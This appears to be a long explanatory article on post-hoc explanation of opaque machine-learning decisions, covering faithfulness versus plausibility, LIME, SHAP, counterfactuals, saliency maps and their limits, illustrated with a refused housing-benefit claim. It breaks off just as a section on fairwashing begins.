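# Post-hoc explanation and rationalisation of decisions made by opaque learned models

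## What does it mean to decide by one procedure and give reasons by another?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision, produced afterwards by a different procedure from the one that made the decision. The practice is older than computers, but machine learning has made it routine. A program extracts statistical patterns from thousands of past cases and scores each new case without leaving any reasoning that a person could read. Banks, hospitals, insurers, universities and welfare agencies use such scores. The people affected still ask why, and the organisation has to find an answer by some other means. The value of that answer depends on how it was produced, as one refused application can show.

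Suppose a woman applies to her city for housing benefit. The city's model uses about forty facts about each applicant to estimate the probability that the claim is invalid, and the city refuses any claim that scores above 0.70. Hers scores 0.81. Her score is above the threshold because she has lived at three addresses in two years and changed jobs in the month before she applied. With average values for both, the model would have given her 0.55. Her file also lacks one payslip, and the city's rules permit a refusal when proof of income is incomplete. The model does not take missing payslips into account, so the gap did not affect her score.

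She asks for the reasons, and the city can supply them in three ways. It can run an explanation program, which varies the inputs, records how the score changes (the next section describes the methods) and lists the main factors: number of addresses and time in current job. It can give the file and the outcome to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, and have it write the letter. That letter is courteous and clear, and it states that the city could not verify her income because a payslip was missing. Or an official can look at the score, open the file, notice the missing payslip, and write and sign much the same letter himself.

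### Causes and justifications

The city's model is an *opaque model*, meaning one learned from data in a way that leaves people unable to follow how it gets from input to output, because it is too complex or because somebody keeps it secret. The two causes need different remedies. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, calls opacity "shallow" when the institution could find out the reasons but does not pass them on, "standard" when its own experts do not know them either, and "deep" when no effort by experts could remove it. A court can remedy shallow opacity by ordering disclosure, but such an order achieves little with a large neural network. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, points out that all the weights in such a network can be inspected but still have no intelligible meaning in terms of the network's subject matter.

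The applicant's "why?" is ambiguous. Müller observes that people who ask it after a refusal want a *justification* as well as a causal explanation. A justification gives reasons why the decision is right or permitted, whether or not those reasons caused it. The missing payslip is a justification in this sense, but the three addresses that caused the refusal may not be.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which are the ones a person acts on. In its example, reducing child obesity is a normative reason for a Chancellor to tax sugary drinks, but a corrupt Chancellor may introduce the same tax because it will profit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she then gives a speech about obesity, everything she says may be true and still mislead the public about why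 the tax exists. The entry also includes reasons that explain an action without favouring it or having motivated anyone. The factors that raise a model's score fit best in this third category, since a scoring model has no motives.

Explanation programs describe causes of this kind, but only indirectly. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) distinguish transparency, which concerns how a model works internally, from post-hoc interpretation, which concerns how it behaved. In most of the methods they reviewed, the explanation offered is a simplified approximation of the complex model. They compare this to Newtonian physics, which is good enough for most engineering but wrong at very large and very small scales. Unlike an engineer, who knows roughly where Newtonian physics fails, a benefit applicant doesn't know where the approximation fails, so she may mistake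 a statement about cases close to her own for a description of the whole model.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation's *faithfulness* is how well it identifies the factors that produced the output, and its *plausibility* is how convincing its reader finds it, whether or not it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers in natural language processing kept conflating the two. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is much like the city's second option. A separate text generator learns to explain a model's decisions by imitating explanations that people have written. Training makes its output more like a good explanation but does not tie that output to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge sees a prediction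 of reoffending and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning.

In the housing case, the list of factors is fairly faithful but not very plausible, since the applicant will wonder what her old addresses have to do with her rent. The paragraph about the payslip is plausible but false as an account of the score, because she would still have scored 0.81 with the payslip in the file. It may nevertheless be a good justification. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes a similar distinction about the reasoning text that language models write before an answer, which can be a valid proof of the answer without being the computation that produced it.

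The city could combine the two methods by having the language model turn the list of factors into prose. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, see promise in this because the most faithful explanations are often the hardest for non-experts to use. They also warn that the prose can over-interpret the technical output, omit parts of it, or invent causal claims, and they want a verification step before anyone relies on it. A sentence such as "people who move often tend to conceal income" would be an invented causal claim. The explanation program reported that the number of addresses raised the score, but it had no information on why.

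Readers cannot tell whether an explanation describes how a model reached its decision by judging how good the explanation looks. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings always measure plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to rate faithfulness would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the system reached them.

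A test of faithfulness therefore has to change something and check whether the explanation changes too. One such test replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes this test from work by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018. A method that still gives the same explanation has explained nothing about the model. If the city's program still listed "number of addresses" after the weights were replaced, the list would reflect the program's own tendencies.

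Any explanation shorter than the model loses information, so Jacovi and Goldberg regard perfect faithfulness as unattainable and argue for judging it by degree. How to measure that degree is unsettled. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the available tests rest on different assumptions and that their results vary between tasks and models.

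It is harder to tell whether the official's letter is faithful. If he would have refused the claim over the missing payslip whatever the score, the decision is his and the letter is faithful. If he would have accepted the claim without the payslip at a score of 0.30, the score determined the outcome, and his letter is no more faithful than the machine-written one. The letter would be identical in either case, so to tell which is true, one would have to look at what he does with low-scoring files that also lack a payslip.

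### Finding an answer and proving it

Reasons found after a decision can still have value, and philosophy of science has a standard argument for this. It separates the *context of discovery*, how a scientist comes upon a theory, from the *context of justification*, how the theory stands up to assessment. These terms come from Hans Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938), though Richardson notes in *Freedom in a Scientific Society* that the idea is a good deal older. In the passage quoted in *The Fall of Reichenbach*, discovery belongs to psychology, and justification "alone is to be the object of the logic of science". Karl Popper also held that how a new idea occurs to someone has no bearing on whether it is valid. Both positions rest on the view that an idea's merit does not depend on how anyone reached it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* traces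 the rise of that view.

Later philosophers rejected parts of this, especially the idea that discovery is a flash of intuition beyond rational analysis. Paul Hoyningen-Huene suggested that the core use of the distinction is to separate descriptive questions from normative ones, and *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts* (Aufrecht, 2018) extends his project. This separation also applies to the housing office, where what raised the score is a descriptive question and whether the city may refuse her is a normative one. A correct answer to either question does not settle the other.

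A very clear example came from mathematics in July 2026. The Jacobian conjecture concerned polynomial maps from several complex numbers to the same number of complex numbers. According to the conjecture, such a map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, has the same non-zero value everywhere. Work with the AI model Claude Fable led to a counterexample in three variables. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, so it has no inverse.

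A patient student can confirm all this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also confirmed it with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao remarks that the map looks like a miracle at first sight, since more than a thousand coefficients have to vanish, and that mathematicians found a geometric explanation only after the conjecture had been disproved. Nobody needed to know how the model found the map, because the proof doesn't mention the model.

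Duede describes a looser partnership in knot theory. Mathematicians suspected a link between the geometry of a knot and a number called its signature, and trained a neural network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. They found that three measurements mattered most to its predictions and used these to formulate a conjecture. The network helped them find the conjecture, but the eventual proof did not rely on it. Duede considers this use of opaque models harmless as long as the idea is justified by means other than those that produced it. He expects opacity to do harm when a high-stakes decision, such as a medical diagnosis, is based on the output itself. A refusal of housing benefit is such a decision, unless someone establishes on other grounds that the claim is invalid.

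### When a review adds information

We can partly calculate whether the official's review supplies such grounds. Suppose the model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right and 200 are wrong. Anna searches each file for a reason to support the answer on her screen. Because the files are long and there are many rules, she finds one for 98% of the right answers and 95% of the wrong ones. Ben works out the entitlement from the documents before he looks at the model's answer, then compares the two. He approves 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones.

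| | Anna looks for support | Ben works it out afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved (of 800) | 784 | 760 |
| Wrong answers approved (of 200) | 190 | 40 |
| All approvals | 974 | 800 |
| Share of approvals that are right | 80.5% | 95% |

Before any review, an applicant should give the model's answer an 80% chance of being right. Ben's approval raises that to 95%. Anna's raises it by half a percentage point, for all the reading she has done. The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

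odds after approval = odds before × (approval rate for right answers ÷ approval rate for wrong answers)

The odds before review are 4 to 1. Anna's review multiplies them by 98/95, or about 1.03, and Ben's by 95/20, or 4.75, which gives 19 to 1. Anna upholds right answers slightly more often than Ben does, so a city that audited only how often its officials uphold sound decisions would rank her above him. But nearly all the difference between them is in how often they uphold wrong answers.

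Ben's review is an *independent check* because it could have led him to reject the model's answer, and would do so more often when the answer is wrong. Anna's comes very close to *rationalisation*, which means assembling reasons for an outcome already fixed, by a process that would have supported another outcome as readily. The term describes the process and does not imply that she is dishonest or that the outcome is wrong. Each reason she writes down may be true, relevant and sufficient in law, and four in five of the answers she defends are right, although her review did not make them right.

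Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point without numbers in the 2007 essay *The Bottom Line*. One of two sealed boxes contains a diamond, and a "clever arguer" hires himself out to whichever owner bids more. He first writes at the bottom of a page that his client's box holds the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign in its favour. Once he has written the last line, nothing he adds above it can make it more likely to be true. A curious inquirer lists the signs on both boxes before writing an estimate at the bottom. The resulting page may look much the same, but its last line would have been different if the signs had been different.

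A reply, *Against the Bottom Line*, argues that writing the conclusion first is not wrong, since every conclusion comes from some procedure and what matters is how good that procedure was. The two essays are compatible. In the housing office, the model reaches the conclusion and is right 80% of the time. If that is good enough, Anna's letters do no harm to the decisions. However, they give applicants a reason to believe that a second safeguard exists.

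A later check can make up for an unreliable source when the check is as strong as a mathematical proof. Suppose a source is right once in a thousand tries, and a checker passes every right answer and one wrong answer in a million. An approved answer is then 99.9% likely to be right. Ben's review is much weaker. If he reviewed a model that was right only 10% of the time, an answer he approved would be about 35% likely to be right. The quality of the source therefore still matters a great deal when checks are of ordinary human strength.

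Ben's 20% also has to hold for the errors this particular model makes. If the model went wrong because the tax register shows an income the applicant never had, and Ben works from the same register, his review is not an independent check and he will repeat the mistake without realising it.

### Why organisations separate the two tasks

Organisations usually cite accuracy as their reason for using opaque models. A model that combines forty facts in complicated ways may predict better than any rule short enough to print in a letter, but this has to be measured in each case. Some researchers, notably Cynthia Rudin, argue for models that people can read from the start.

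Often the organisation did not build the model. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, describe automated decisions in Europe as chains of models, data sources, software services and business rules controlled by different companies. The customer's records often show the inputs and outputs of a bought-in service but not the version of the model, the instructions given to it or the thresholds in force that day. Suppliers replace models, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. If the supplier also treats the workings as a trade secret, the city may be unable to give the true cause of a refusal even if it wants to.

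The law in many places requires the city to give reasons, and a score alone does not meet that requirement. The quickest ways to meet it add the least. A language model drafts a letter in seconds, and Anna can get through a stack of files while Ben is still adding up payslips.

Sociologists have a more general account. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that many organisations keep elaborate formal procedures that have little to do with their daily work because the procedures give them legitimacy. Courts, governments and the public expect a proper organisation to have certain offices, professions and procedures, and an organisation that has them gains support and resources whether or not they improve its output. But following the procedures strictly would interfere with the work, and inspecting the work closely would show how far it departs from them. The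 organisation therefore lets its procedures and its work diverge, which Meyer and Rowan called *decoupling*. It leaves the work to professionals, keeps its goals vague, avoids collecting figures on results, and makes inspection a formality. In their example, hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates.

Meyer and Rowan did not consider this fraud. People in a decoupled organisation assume that their colleagues are competent and acting in good faith, and often work hard to make that true. An official who signs refusals may believe that the model's developers have tested it, while the developers believe that officials catch its mistakes.

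The 1977 article is a theoretical argument with illustrations and doesn't measure how common decoupling is. It suggests that decoupling should be rare where customers can easily judge the product, as with cars, and frequent in schools and government offices, whose results are hard to appraise. Benefit refusals are harder to appraise than most results, because the agency usually loses track of a person it wrongly turned away unless she appeals. An agency can truthfully announce that an official reviewed every refusal even if it doesn't know how many wrong ones he approved. That approval rate distinguishes Ben from Anna, but on Meyer and Rowan's account, organisations of this kind avoid collecting such figures.

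## How is an explanation computed for a decision already made, and how much does it reveal?

Of the three ways the city could answer the refused applicant, only the explanation program examines the model. Many explanation methods need only the model's scores for altered applications, so they work even when the supplier keeps the model's workings secret. Others also need the model's *gradients*, the rates at which the output changes as each input changes. Either way, the explanation describes one decision and is much smaller than the model. The applicant will usually want to use it beyond that decision, for example to judge whether she would qualify after another year in her job.

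### A simple model fitted around one case

Perhaps the best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME builds a *surrogate model*, a simple model that imitates an opaque one. Its surrogate imitates the opaque model only near a single input.

The program first describes the case in terms of parts that a person can recognise and that it can switch off, such as the words of a message or the patches of an image. It makes several thousand copies of the case with random selections of parts switched off, and runs the opaque model on each. Copies that resemble the original count for more: a copy at distance D gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where σ is a width that the user sets. Finally the program fits a linear model to the weighted results, using no more than a fixed number of parts.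 In symbols, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the opaque model, L is the squared difference between the outputs of f and g over the copies, π stands for the weights, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The output is a short list of parts with a number beside each. If a model has classed a patient as having flu, sneezing and headache might count towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue against it.

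Such a list can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen messages right. For one message, LIME listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which belong to the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. This gave the researchers a lead that they could confirm by counting words. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

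LIME's inventors pointed out two of its limits. No list of image patches can explain why a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", and no linear model will closely imitate a model whose output is strongly nonlinear even near the case. They suggest measuring how closely the surrogate fits the copies and telling the user. The result also depends on the width σ and on which copies the program happened to draw. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), a study of uncertainty in LIME, warns users not to overlook this variation.

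### Dividing the score among the inputs

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which produces a *feature attribution*, an explanation that gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. SHAP calculates these numbers using a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. The players are the facts about the applicant, and the gain is the difference between the model's output for her and its average output for a reference population.

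Let v(S) be the output one would expect knowing only the facts in the set S, with the rest filled in from the population. With d facts in all, the contribution of fact j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain j. The factorials make this an average over orders. Imagine revealing the facts one at a time and noting how far the expected output moves when fact j appears; φⱼ is the average of that movement over all possible orders.

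Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive attribution with three properties. The contributions plus the population average add up to the output. A missing fact contributes nothing. If the model is changed so that a fact's effect grows or stays the same in every combination, its contribution does not fall. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the uniqueness holds only after somebody has fixed the function v, and that this choice matters, so the theorem alone does not make SHAP the one correct answer.

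Suppose a lender's model outputs 1, a refusal, for applicants who have both a low income and a past default, and 0 for everyone else. The two features are independent in the population. An applicant with both asks why she was refused.

| | Population A: 50% low income, 10% defaults | Population B: 10% low income, 50% defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, knowing nothing | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Knowing only her low income | 0.10 | 0.50 |
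| Knowing only her past default | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Knowing both | 1 | 1 |
| **Contribution of income** | **0.275** | **0.675** |
| **Contribution of the default** | **0.675** | **0.275** |

In population A, learning her income raises the expected output from 0.05 to 0.10 if it comes first, and from 0.50 to 1 if it comes second. Income's contribution is the average of these two increases, 0.05 and 0.50, which is 0.275. For the default, the increases are 0.45 and 0.90, which average 0.675. The two contributions and the starting value of 0.05 add up to the output of 1, as they should.

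The main reason for the refusal is the default when the applicant is compared with population A, and her income when she is compared with population B, although neither she nor the model has changed. The feature that is rarer in the population gets the larger share, because learning that she has a rare feature is more informative. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes attributions of this kind as dividing up the difference from a reference output, so each column correctly explains why she was refused when a typical member of that population would not have been. A letter that gives the "main reason" without naming the population omits the comparison that the reason depends on. It also leaves the lender free to pick the more convenient population, a possibility discussed in the next section.

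The forty facts in the housing office example form 2⁴⁰ sets, more than a trillion, so programs estimate the contributions from a sample of sets. One version, KernelSHAP, uses a weighted regression like LIME's, with weights chosen to recover the Shapley values. Programs also commonly fill in the unknown facts as if they were independent, which can produce applicants who could not exist, such as a nineteen-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The model's scores for these applicants are then used to compute the explanation.

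### The smallest change that reverses the decision

A *counterfactual explanation* states a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people such statements about automated decisions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, write the task as a minimisation:

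minimise ‖v‖ subject to c(x₀ + v) ≠ c(x₀)

Here x₀ is the applicant's file, c is the decision, v is the change to the file and ‖v‖ is its size. The output is an altered file, which the lender can turn into a sentence such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been above the limit".

The lender's applicant has two counterfactuals, since either a higher income or a clean record would have reversed the decision. If every altered fact counts as one change, they are equally good. On any other measure, which one is better depends on how many euros of income count for as much as one default, which the model does not determine. The choice matters to her because she may be able to raise her income but cannot undo the default. The counterfactuals also show that removing either reason reverses the decision, whereas a reader who sees SHAP values of 0.675 for one and 0.275 for the other is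 likely to think that removing the smaller one would do less good.

For a complicated model, it is difficult to find the smallest change that would alter the decision, so programs search by rules of thumb and stop when they find a similar case with a different outcome. They seldom guarantee that no closer case exists.

### Heat maps

For images, the usual explanation is a *saliency map*, a picture in which bright areas mark the pixels that mattered most. The simplest version takes the gradient of the model's output with respect to each pixel. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, gives the example of a two-input model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂).

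In deep networks the gradient is often noisy, and several methods try to reduce the noise. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many copies of the image, each with a little random noise added. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, often an all-black image, to the real image, then multiplies that average by the change in each pixel. Guided Backpropagation alters the gradients as they pass back through the network. Each method produces a map that indicates where in the image the model was sensitive, but not what it detected there. On the map for a chest X-ray, a bright patch might be a response to the edge of a tumour or to a hospital's watermark printed over the same spot.

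### What the reader can rule out

All four methods give the reader new information, but she may still learn nothing about how the model treats other cases. Günther and colleagues define precisely when she does. They start from the set of all functions that the reader thinks the model might be. Knowing her own score lets her rule out every function that would have given her a different one, and the explanation lets her rule out those that would have received a different explanation. The explanation is *informative* if, for a random selection of other applicants, there is some chance that it excludes a pattern of scores that was still possible before she read it. Otherwise, it is uninformative.

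This standard is easy to meet, because an explanation only has to rule out something about how the model treats a tiny neighbourhood of similar applicants. Gradients still don't meet it when the model could be any differentiable function (one with a well-defined slope everywhere).

To see why, suppose that the housing score depended on one number, the applicant's time in her job. The program reports that her score is 0.81 and that it is falling at a rate of 0.01 a month. If she knows that the model is a straight line, she can work out every other score. In fifteen months hers will be 0.66, below the refusal threshold of 0.70. But suppose the line may have tiny ripples in it. With t as the number of months from now, consider

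0.81 + 0.01t − 0.0001 sin(200t)

This function also starts at 0.81 and at first falls at a rate of 0.01 a month, because at t = 0 the slope of the ripple is −0.02 and the slope of the line is +0.01. But the ripples never shift the score by more than one ten-thousandth, so the score follows the line upward and reaches 0.96 after fifteen months. The two functions have the same prediction and explanation but imply opposite advice.

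The general proof uses the same trick. It starts with any function that fits the applicant's score and any finite list of other people. One can bend the function inside a region around her that is too small to contain any of them, until its slope at her position matches the reported one. This leaves the other people's scores unchanged, so the reported slope rules out no possible scores for them.

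SHAP fails for decision trees of unlimited depth, although it looks safer because it draws on the whole population. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes/no questions, such as whether someone has been in a job for more than six months, and gives the same score to all cases in the same final group, or "leaf". An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the overall average and on the scores of cases that share at least one exact value with hers. When the inputs are continuous measurements, people drawn at random almost never share an exact value with her. A deep enough tree can therefore put each of them in a separate small leaf and give them any score without changing her explanation. A tree limited to K questions in a row has at most 2ᴷ leaves. Once a large enough sample has used up those leaves, the tree can no longer score each new person independently, and the SHAP values do rule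 out some possible scores.

Because the lender's model is so simple, SHAP reveals all of it to the applicant, provided she already knew that it used only two yes/no facts. Sixteen rules take two yes/no facts and return a yes or no, and eight of them refuse an applicant who has both a low income and a default. Only one of those eight would give her contributions of 0.275 and 0.675 against population A.

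For counterfactuals, the result depends on whether the search program guarantees that it has found the *nearest* file with a different outcome, which most do not. With that guarantee, every file closer to the applicant's must share her outcome, which is informative about any kind of model. Without it, the counterfactual shows the decision only at a single point, and an unrestricted differentiable function could behave in any way around that point. Such a counterfactual is still informative if the model is a tree of limited depth, or if it is a function that cannot change faster than a known rate and the program also reports the counterfactual's score.

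Collecting more explanations does not help. Günther and colleagues proved that their negative results on gradients, SHAP and counterfactuals hold for any finite number of explanations, because a sufficiently flexible function can satisfy each one in its own small region. Extra knowledge about the model does help. If the city could guarantee that the slope in the one-number example never shifts by more than 0.0002 from one month to the next, the applicant would know that her score in fifteen months will be between about 0.64 and 0.68. But somebody has to establish that guarantee, and this is easiest for the models that least need explaining. Günther and colleagues suspect that this is true generally, and that local explanations are useful for every case only when the model is already simple. This gives some support to Rudin's argument for using readable models in the first place.

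The theorems apply to tabular data, not text or images, and concern what a reader can rule out with certainty. A model trained on real files is unlikely to have ripples that mislead a particular applicant, and a reader who assumes it is fairly smooth may often be right. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations are useful rules of thumb for exploring data and finding bugs, but object to relying on them in high-risk decisions, where the person affected would have to trust that the model is smooth.

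### From contributions to advice

Whether real models are smooth enough is partly an empirical question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) contains a theorem and measurements relevant to it. The researchers considered two common uses of attributions: deciding whether to raise or lower an input to get a better result, and finding out whether the model responds to an input at all.

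Their theorem applies to attributions that are *complete*, meaning that they add up to the difference from a baseline, and *linear*, meaning that when inputs do not interact each gets the contribution it would have had alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both. Suppose a user has some rule for reading the numbers, such as "if the contribution is positive, raising this input will raise the score". Let the sensitivity be the rate at which the rule detects a behaviour when it is present, and the specificity the rate at which it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. Then for any rule whatever,

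specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss matches the theorem's bound, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. The theorem requires continuous inputs, a baseline that includes cases some distance from the applicant's, and a class of models that includes simple piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks do.

The cause is the same as in the lender's example. Contributions have to account for the whole gap between the applicant and the baseline, so they depend on how the model treats people quite unlike her, while she wants to know how it treats files very like her own. A positive contribution therefore does not imply that raising the input raises the score, and a contribution of zero does not imply that the model ignores the input. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain entry criteria had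 no effect on the survival measure, which may be true but does not follow from the values.

Attributions could still do well on typical models despite a worst-case theorem. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images, and compared the attributions for twenty examples with what happened when they changed the inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, which is plausible because both tasks concerned small changes. On images every method was near chance, and nobody could have known beforehand which method would work on which dataset.

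These were small networks and two specific tasks, so the results don't show that SHAP is useless for every purpose, but they do undermine the use a refused applicant would most naturally make of it. A more direct way to get what she wants is to change the file and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a model responds to a group of ten inputs, with no false alarms and more than 90% of real responses detected, if its output cannot change faster than a known rate. The number of runs rises steeply as the group gets larger. But one applicant asking about one change needs only one run, in which the city enters her file with sixteen months in the job and reads off the score.

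### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One described a refused loan for which one method showed a bankruptcy pushing the model towards refusal, while another showed it pushing the model towards approval.

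The researchers then measured the disagreement among six methods on four datasets. One dataset held seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants and a risk rating from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The researchers trained a neural network on it and compared the methods in pairs. Ten of the fifteen pairs ranked the seven facts in partly opposite orders for a number of defendants. Disagreement was greater for a credit dataset with twenty facts, and greater still for a network that sorted news stories by topic. There, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than a tenth of the time. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP, both working with the same large patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, working pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

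Some of this disagreement is harmless in principle. A gradient describes the effect of a slight change and a SHAP value describes a comparison with a population, so they can differ and both be correct, as different SHAP values were in the lender's example. But people using the methods generally did not resolve disagreements by considering what each method measures. When Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted to not knowing what to do. In practice, the reason an applicant receives may depend on which program the analyst prefers.

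*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more about it. This would spare analysts from having to choose between methods. It would help the applicant less, because methods that agree can still mislead her about what to change.

### Explanations of untrained networks

Agreement with common sense also does not reliably show that an explanation reflects what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by replacing models' learned weights with random numbers, as described in the previous section. They randomised all the weights at once, one layer after another, and single layers on their own. They also trained models on data with shuffled labels, so that there was no real relationship to learn. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the maps from Guided Backpropagation and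 a related method, Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the model's weights or its training data.

Such maps could reassure someone, because an outline of the right object looks like evidence that the model attended to it. But a program that only traces edges will also outline the bird in a photograph or the heart in a scan. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) cites edge detectors for this reason and runs the random-weights test on its own new method, whose maps did change.

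Later work made it less clear which methods fail the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation's maps picked out the right object in trained models and looked different for models with random weights, so its earlier failure had depended partly on the choice of images. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unaltered do respond to random weights. Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the model, not that it describes the model correctly.

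*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the worry to methods that look inside a network. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "activity" that appeared to track the emotions shown. They had run so many comparisons, without correcting for the number, that some were bound to succeed by chance. In the AI version, BERT, a language model given random weights, processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its internal values had a statistically significant correlation with whether a review was favourable, and a simple classifier trained on those values could predict this better than chance.

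The paper acknowledges that the correlations would disappear under a standard statistical correction. The classifier's success is more troublesome, because even an untrained network passes on information about its input words, which a reader could mistake for something the network had learned. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and counting only what the trained network adds. An organisation with access to its model's weights could apply the same check to the explanations it sends out.

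### Whether an explanation has to be exact

So far the standard has been accuracy about the model. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that this is a higher standard than we apply to people. When a council bans tall buildings, it gives two or three reasons, such as protecting a park, and these are usually enough for us to judge the decision without scanning the members' brains. Such an account is highly idealised. Zerilli thinks it works because it is brief enough to understand and lets people predict what the council would do in other cases. If an explanation of a neural network has the same two qualities, it should often be acceptable too, even if the network computes its answers quite differently.

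Zerilli supports this with an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. A network that told wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background, because the wolves in its training pictures generally stood in snow. LIME's explanation left out nearly everything about the network, yet anyone who read it could see that the reason was bad. A short explanation can sometimes capture most of what a complicated system does. Zerilli also mentions a tool for predicting reoffending that used 137 variables, although researchers could predict its ratings from a person's age and number of previous convictions.

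This is a good reply to anyone who rejects explanations merely for being simplified. It does not conflict with the theorems, because Zerilli accepts a simplified explanation only if it predicts the model's behaviour, and the theorems imply that a reader often can't tell from the explanation alone whether it does. But the organisation can find out by testing it. Suppose the city sums up its model as "refuse people with three or more recent addresses and less than six months in their job", applies this rule to 500 files, and finds that it gives the same decision as the model in 460. The rule's *fidelity*, the share of cases in which a surrogate gives the same output as the model it imitates, is then 92%. An applicant who learns this figure knows roughly how far to trust the rule, though the figure for files like hers would be more useful.

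The test has to include altered files as well as real ones. Zerilli considers a model that rates prisoners by criminal history and age, which correlate with race in the data, but does not use race itself. An explanation that cited race might predict the ratings well. He calls such an explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it captures a real pattern in the model's decisions. He is surely right about its value to someone investigating discrimination, but it would mislead a prisoner who wants to know what produced his own rating, because the model never received race as an input.

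Zerilli allows that some cases call for more than a brief account, including malfunctions and correlations that nobody can interpret. A model may find that patients with asthma are more likely to recover from pneumonia. The likely cause is that doctors treat them more aggressively, and a doctor who concluded that asthma protects people would send home patients who need treatment. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfect explanation of a perfectly predictive model would not establish that the world works as the model does. In the pneumonia case, the doctor would need to know how hospitals treat patients with asthma, which examining the model would not reveal.

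## Can an explanation be chosen to make an unfair model look fair?

A surrogate's fidelity is useful to someone who wants to predict the model's decisions, but it is a poor guide to whether the model treats men and women alike. A surrogate can match a discriminatory model in nine cases out of ten and still show no discrimination.

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named this risk and defined it as promoting the false perception that a company's models are fair when they might not be. In their main scenario, which they call rationalisation, a group of people complains about a company's decisions, and the company answers with a readable surrogate model that is fairer than the model it actually used.

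### How high fidelity can hide a gap

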